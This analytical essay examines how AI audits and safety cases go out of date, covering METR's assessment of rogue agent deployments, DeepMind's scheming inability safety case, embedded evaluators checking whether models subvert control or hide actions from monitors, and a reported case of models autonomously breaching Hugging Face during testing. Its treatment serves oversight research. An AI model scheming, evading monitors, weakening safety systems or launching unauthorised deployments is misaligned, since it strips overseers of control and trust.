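An assurance about a model can become less reliable even if the model stays the same, because attackers find new ways around its safeguards. Those attacks don't affect a rule that lets a safety committee stop a release.

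The comparison gives reasons for these ratings but no measurements. Auditors could test the ratings by re-examining the same companies after six and twelve months and recording what share of the findings at each level still held.

Recent changes at OpenAI suggest that the rating for governance may be too optimistic. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 16 September 2026) reported that the company was rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Its terms for outside assessors have changed too. In 2025, OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*). A year later it agreed that one assessor, Transluce, would have editorial control over its own report, though OpenAI could request redactions. A governance audit from early 2026 would have been out of date on both points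 by the end of the year. But these changes come from one company in one eventful year, so they don't show how quickly governance findings go out of date on average.

Assessments of companies can also become outdated because the models change. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, the research organisation METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, and whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the assessment "entity-based rather than model-specific." METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust.

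METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a repeat for late 2026. Although the finding was about companies, METR did not expect it to last a year. Agents' opportunity depends partly on a company's safeguards, but their means depend on their capabilities, so the conclusion changes if the agents become more capable while the safeguards stay the same.

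Readers may also have trouble comparing the first report with the second. METR let each company withdraw silently before approving any disclosure. If one of the four companies is missing from the second report, readers may not learn whether it declined to take part or left after seeing METR's findings.

Governance findings may stay valid longer than findings about models partly because they establish less. The finding that a safety committee can stop a release remains true even if the committee fails to stop ten releases that it should have stopped. To predict that the developer's models will be acceptable, an auditor also needs evidence that the committee recognises bad releases and uses its power.

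### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond single models. They warn of "abstraction errors," in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole system or company. For example, an audit of released products would miss harm that an unreleased model causes inside the company.

Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit supports:

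- **AAL-1**, the short audit that relies heavily on what the company says about itself, covers particular systems. Brundage and colleagues call it the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for leading developers.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
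- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

A higher assurance level means more confidence in a conclusion when the auditor reaches it, but does not necessarily make the conclusion valid for longer. An AAL-2 audit may firmly establish how a company tested its models in May and provide no evidence about June. AAL-4 would keep its conclusions current by checking continuously, so it would not depend on practices staying the same.

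Until that is possible, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine governance and safety culture periodically and in depth, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use software to monitor things that change quickly, such as API behaviour. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one fails. This approach uses the first premise to set the schedule, but does not treat a good governance audit as an assessment of the next model.

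### Safety cases that state when they end

Such assumptions are easiest to find when a developer has written out its whole argument in a safety case. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. In outline, it argues:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
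2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The first premise is not about any particular model, so if it is true, DeepMind can reuse it in later safety cases. The second depends on tests of one model and may be false of its successor.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after about four person-months of work. They doubted the first premise from the start, because people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. An AI with similar access might need only one bad change that nobody catches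 to do such damage. If the reviewers are right, this part of the safety case was never valid, so an expiry date would not have helped.

For the second premise, the reviewers asked how long the case was meant to stay valid and why. They describe a rule in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level of ability. If a model stays under the threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test is also below the critical level. An earlier result can therefore cover a model that did not exist when DeepMind ran the test.

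This is a transfer assumption with a safety margin, and it holds only if abilities grow slowly enough. If the alert threshold is *A*, the critical level is *C* and ability grows by at most *r* per month, the longest safe interval between tests is

(*C* − *A*) / *r*.

Suppose the alert threshold is a score of 60 and the critical level is 80. A model that scores just under 60 is about 20 points below the critical level. If scores rise by 5 points a month, the next test is due within four months, or within two if they rise by 10. To justify the interval, the developer needs evidence about the fastest plausible growth, including sudden jumps, because the model that reaches the critical level could improve much faster than average.

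The reviewers doubted that the relevant abilities would grow slowly, because situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth also make an AI product more useful. DeepMind is therefore working to increase abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. The reviewers wanted the case to include a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

Under such a clause, the case might lapse after three months, or sooner if any later version passes one of the stealth tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed or if staff notice the model hiding an action from its monitors.

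Changes to the model's surroundings can also void the case, but only if the case describes those surroundings. The reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's argument included long-term memory, access to tools and protective filters. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the argument still covers the model once it has long-term memory or another department can use it.

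The reviewers also describe how models could undermine the practices meant to control them. A deployed model might deliberately weaken a company's safety systems, or staff might rely on AI so much that their own checks deteriorate. A later model could then exploit the weakness. In that case, an auditor could not treat the practices as the stable part of the system, because the models would have changed them.

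DeepMind and its reviewers disagree about how strong the argument is, but the reviewers could make specific objections because DeepMind had published it. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or wrote it only as research. A developer has more reason to keep a safety case up to date if its permission to use the model lapses when the case does.

### Assessors inside the company

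Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. An embedded assessor works inside the company for a time, with access to its staff, documents and unreleased models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. It recommends that they cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment (whether models act as their developers intend).

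OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for three of them, and Transluce has published its own.

| Assessor | Question | Main object of study |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
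| METR | Did a model misbehave in ways that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed? | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests work? | A selection of those tests, tried on a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Training runs |

Most of this work concerns particular models and training runs, so applying its findings to later models will require a transfer assumption, as with any other audit. Transluce's assessment is closer to an audit of practices. If it finds that one of OpenAI's tests misses a kind of deception, the finding applies to every later model that OpenAI checks with the same test. METR intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring again, and a weakness there could also affect several models.

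Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what its staff can see and publish. For six weeks from early December, they have access to at least one internal-only model and to models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI.

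Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Those models are newer than the public ones, and some may become the next releases, so the public could miss the findings most relevant to future products. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full results. A company's directors may therefore have newer evidence than its customers about the same practices.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay can protect users, but the published finding may describe a fault that no longer exists. In that case, the assessor should report the dates of the test and the fix, and say whether they tested the repaired version.

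### Apollo and OpenAI disagree about the scope

Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious of the four. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They would look for attempts by models to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them. OpenAI's announcement lists four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages:

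- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers can continue safely only if they can confidently make four very similar claims. These claims are in effect the main branches of a safety case, and Apollo would check each one.

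By early December the two sides were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training." Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo." He also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued.

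Both statements could be partly right, since Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access. If OpenAI plans to start with one part of one training run and add the rest later, Apollo can still assess all four claims. But OpenAI's announcement promised more than that even for the first stage, including several models, test results, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour, though its words "selected" and "relevant" could be read narrowly. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the four claims.

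With access to only part of one model's training, Apollo could check whether that part rewarded subversion. To apply the result to the rest of the training, or to other models, it would have to assume that the result carries over, which is the kind of assumption an audit of practices is supposed to avoid. Apollo could not check the claim about internal use, because the evidence for it is in records of what models did after training.

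Even within training, a clean result from a small sample would be weak evidence. Suppose subversion was rewarded at five random points and Apollo could examine a tenth of the records. It would miss all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. A finding of "no incentive to subvert" would then reflect how little Apollo had seen more than how OpenAI trains its models.

Apollo negotiated the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what employees have said. If it uses that right, its reports can list the models, training stages and dates it examined for each of the four claims. Later readers could then see which claims had any supporting evidence and which parts of OpenAI's process had changed since Apollo's examination.

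## Slow audits and fast releases

Even if Apollo lists every model it examined and when, OpenAI may have released a newer one by the time anyone reads the list. Academic studies usually take even longer to appear. Three studies from 2026 used different methods to measure how far published research on language models lags behind the models themselves.

### How old are the tested models?

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, collected 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, the latest from 28 November 2026. Gabashvili found that the median publication appeared 474 days, or nearly sixteen months, after the release of the newest model it tested.

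| Year of publication | Median age of newest model | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 365 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 654 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 996 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 | 531 days | 1,295 days | 97.0% |

The rise since 2023 is partly an artefact, because almost no two-year-old chatbots existed for a 2023 paper to test. Gabashvili also found nearly all the early papers through existing reviews and nearly all the 2026 papers through new searches, and the two methods may have turned up different kinds of study.

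More of the delay comes before submission than during peer review. In 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model in each article was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. The journal then took a median of 137 days to publish it. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, the share of articles whose newest model had already been overtaken by a successor would have fallen only from 92% to 74%.

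In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found 11,628 records on generative language models in PubMed, a database of medical research. For about half, they could calculate the time from a model's release to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached about 33 months (10.92 quarters). Researchers moved to newer models, but at little more than half the pace needed to keep the lag constant.

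Randomised trials, which usually provide medicine's strongest evidence, tested models a median of 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than the length of trials. In their data, 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

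The data don't separate these two explanations well. Suppose a team chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was current, and published its trial in 2025. The study would count this as a trial of a discontinued family, although the delay came from the trial itself. For families still in development, the researchers counted from the latest release before publication, even if the trial had used an older version. A trial of an early GPT-4 could therefore take more than a year and still look nearly up to date. That comparison also included only 22 trials.

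### How far behind the best model?

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the distance in capability instead of time. They identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They then looked up the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. For each paper they calculated

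gap = (index of the best model available on the test date) − (index of the best model the paper tested).

The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9.

This gap compares models on the day of the test, so time spent on writing and peer review should not affect it. But only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap depends heavily on this assumption. It is 14.84 points if tests took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if they took place a year before it.

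Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps most tests happen about a year before publication, or researchers who record their dates also choose better models. Either way, researchers tend to test models below the best available, but 10.45 points may greatly overstate the gap.

A large gap also doesn't show that a paper's finding is wrong, even about newer models. The index measures capability, and an audit may measure something that doesn't improve as capability does. The stereotypes that Cao and colleagues measured, for example, weakened over two generations of GPT models and then grew stronger than before. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated none of the experiments, but they found no significant difference in capability between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions and those tested in papers with positive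 ones.

### Do late findings mislead readers?

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that the literature gives an increasingly outdated impression of what AI can do. They imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and whose abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads the abstract could reasonably conclude that current AI cannot diagnose patients. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson likewise warns that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life."

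Late findings mislead only if readers apply them to current systems and those systems behave differently from the ones tested. Gringras and Salahshoor have some evidence for the first condition. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. An AI model classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected its count using 231 papers they had coded themselves. The estimate doesn't show how readers understood the abstracts.

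The second condition varies from finding to finding. Scores in Fan and colleagues' tests changed by an average of 8 points per generation, so a reader who applies an old score to a new model will often be wrong. Some failures may last longer. Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that a failure shared by several obsolete models is very interesting because it may reveal a fundamental limitation of the technology. Reiter's example is a randomised study of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ as medical assistants for the public.

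But models from the same period may also share a failure because their developers used similar training methods, which later developers could change. Repeating part of the study with one current model would be a good test of Reiter's interpretation, because a failure that had disappeared would not be fundamental.

### The case for slow research

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, is a prominent advocate of slower AI research. Google dismissed her in December 2020, and a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In *Timnit Gebru*, a summer 2026 interview in Scientific American, she calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and says that scientists have to spend years on the same question. DAIR's *Towards truly community-centered research* argues that people with firsthand experience of a technology's harms should drive the research. Such research depends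 on trust between researchers and communities, which takes time "beyond the scope of any one project or publication."

Such research can find things that an audit of a model's answers would miss. In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, describes a project on people who label training data and whose instructions are hard to understand and badly translated. In Bulgaria, refugees from Syria did this work in English, although most spoke Levantine Arabic. An auditor who sent 10,000 prompts to a model trained on those labels might measure a high error rate but could not discover this cause. The finding would also remain relevant to a successor trained on the same labels.

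Taking longer does not by itself make research more careful, and late scrutiny has drawbacks. Hanna points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Timnit Gebru Is Building a Slow AI Movement* that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, had been out for about ten years before people examined its problems. Developers were training models on it during that time.

Careful tests sometimes use models about as new as those in simpler tests. Gabashvili found that the newest model in each study had a median age of 266 days in basic evaluations and 275 days in complex ones, measured when authors submitted an article or posted a preprint. Models were somewhat older in studies with human assessors (315 days) than in automated studies (261 days), but the difference could be due to chance. These categories describe how researchers scored the answers, so they provide little evidence about fieldwork that takes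 years.

A second defence of slow research is that people continue to use older models. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) report that 22 models retired by three providers had a median time from release to retirement of 16.4 months. That is less than a month longer than the median age of the newest model in Gabashvili's publications. If both figures applied to the same models, the typical study would appear just before its newest model was retired. The real overlap is probably longer, because the count leaves out models still in service, and people can run openly available models for as long as they like.

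Gebru's criticisms overlap with those in *Frontier Lag*, despite their different positions. Gebru objects to machine-learning researchers who start by asking "Does it generalize?" and end up with something that works well for nobody. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor object to abstracts that generalise from one model to all AI. Both would have less to criticise in a slow study of one system in one place if its title stated those limits.

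### Should releases wait for scrutiny?

Gebru also wants companies to slow down. In the Communications of the ACM interview, she asks why they shouldn't have to show that their products are safe, as makers of food, toys, cars and medicine do. She argues that laws that react to harm come too late, because by then companies "have already moved on to the next thing." Hanna puts less weight on precaution and more on whether a technology works for the people concerned, who may not need AI at all.

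This position assumes that scrutiny before release can find the important problems. It has found some, including faults that government institutes reported and developers fixed before launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time with models before release, while computing costs rise sharply and capabilities become harder to measure. More time would help, but it wouldn't pay for computing or produce better tests.

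Other problems appear only in use. OpenAI's standard evaluations did not detect the sycophancy in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and no test of the CV tool before its release could have shown which applicants would later use chatbots. Testing can also cause harm. Axios reports that during safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

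The length of the delay for companies depends on the kind of scrutiny. If a developer makes a major release every 110 days, a four-week test takes up about a quarter of the interval. A study finished 474 days after a model's release would arrive after four more releases. Making every release wait for research that long would end the current pace of development, which Gebru would welcome. A regulator with more modest aims could require the four-week test before release and fund longer studies afterwards, as long as it had the power to act on their results.

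### When the tested model is gone

Once a provider retires a model, outsiders can no longer check old findings about it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, its model for writing computer code. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan report finding 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts, probably an undercount. They explain that if a researcher fails to repeat a result on a newer model, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong.

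After criticism, OpenAI offered researchers continued access to Codex. Researchers had to apply through a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and the model stayed available only "for a limited period of time." Notice periods have since lengthened, to three months for the gpt-4.1 snapshot that Facchini audited.

Keeping records doesn't solve the problem. Providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act must keep technical documentation for ten years and logs under their control for at least six months. As Ku and Siddiqui point out, neither duty requires anyone to keep the model itself in working order.

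Suppose the CV tool rejects an applicant in March 2026, and she sues the supermarket chain two years later, after the provider has retired the model. The log shows her application and the tool's output. It can't show whether the tool would have recommended her under a different name, because nobody tested that at the time. The March audit can't show this either, because it used made-up applicants.

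Running her application through the replacement model could give a misleading answer. Siddiqui had given several models the same 50 cases to approve or decline. Ku compared two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq had recommended as Llama's replacement. They disagreed on 19 of the 50 cases (38%), and approvals fell from 23 with Llama to 6 with GPT-OSS. Ku made this comparison after the fact, and the models had run with different settings, which may account for part of the difference. Chance probably accounts for little of it, because when Siddiqui sent each case to a model three times, the decision varied for only about 2% of model-case pairs.

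Ku and Siddiqui propose that organisations preserve evidence while the model still works by saving the exact version, settings, instructions and raw answers, along with tests of the alternatives that someone may later ask about. The supermarket chain could take a random sample of real applications, resubmit each one under a different name on the same day, and store both answers.

The chain would also need repeats to measure how often the tool's answer changes by chance. Even after thirty identical answers to one application, the model could still give a different answer about 11% of the time. Ku and Siddiqui want the file to list the questions nobody tested, so that a later reviewer reports them as unanswerable instead of putting them to the replacement without saying so.

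### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to report the date of the test. A Times Higher Education article on a survey of students' misuse of AI recommends that researchers put the timing in the title or abstract, where casual readers will see it. It also advises teachers to treat the survey with caution because the results are "now historical data." Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist with three core items: the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed, and whether the model used reasoning. These items would add about 500 characters to most papers, and the test date would add only a few more.

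Authors have a reason to leave such details out, since a dated title makes a paper look old as soon as it is published, so journals would have to require them. Of the 58 randomised trials in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data that named a model, half did not identify the version in the title or abstract, though some may have done so later in the paper.

Dating a finding shows readers how old it is, but not whether it still holds. To check that, researchers could repeat their most important test on a current model just before publication. This takes little work if the audit is automated. An auditor would need about 1,250 pairs, instead of the original 10,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.0-point gap in the CV tool. This test could miss a smaller gap, so a null result would not show that the problem had gone.

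Repeating a study with human participants costs much more, as does repeating one like the TikTok re-audit, which took nine person-months. Authors might also be tempted to keep only the more striking result. They should therefore commit in advance to one repeat, on a stated date, and publish both results. Researchers also need money for access to good models. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for it, but they did not test whether cost is the reason researchers choose older models.

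Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. A hospital trial of an AI assistant could switch to a newer model halfway through and compare both with ordinary care. Its results would be more current, but each model would have only half the patients, so the margin of error for each would be about 1.4 times as wide. The overall average would describe a mixture of the two models, and no hospital is likely to use such a mixture.

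If researchers release their test code, other people can repeat the test after every update, but developers may also train a model to pass it. To guard against this, an auditor could publish the program that creates and scores the applications but keep some of the job postings and CVs secret. Gabashvili suggests releasing a dated package of code, protocols and raw outputs before journal review is finished. Readers would get the evidence months earlier, but some of it would contain errors that reviewers would have caught.

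None of this helps if the question is about a model that no longer runs. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that researchers use open models, which nobody can withdraw from them. That works for questions about language models in general, but an auditor who wants to know how a commercial hiring tool treats people has to test the model that the tool uses.

Providers could instead keep retired models for research. A provider could load an old model for one week every few months and process all the waiting requests together, rather than run it all year. It would have to pay for the hardware and staff, and it would have to control access to models with outdated safeguards. An independent body should decide who gets access, since a provider has little reason to help someone confirm an embarrassing result.

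Automated audits can keep pace with releases, and there is little reason to run a test like the 10,000 pairs by hand. The risk is that researchers will favour questions they can automate. An automated test could have shown within hours how a new model treats names, but it would not have shown that the instructions for labelling the training data were hard to understand.
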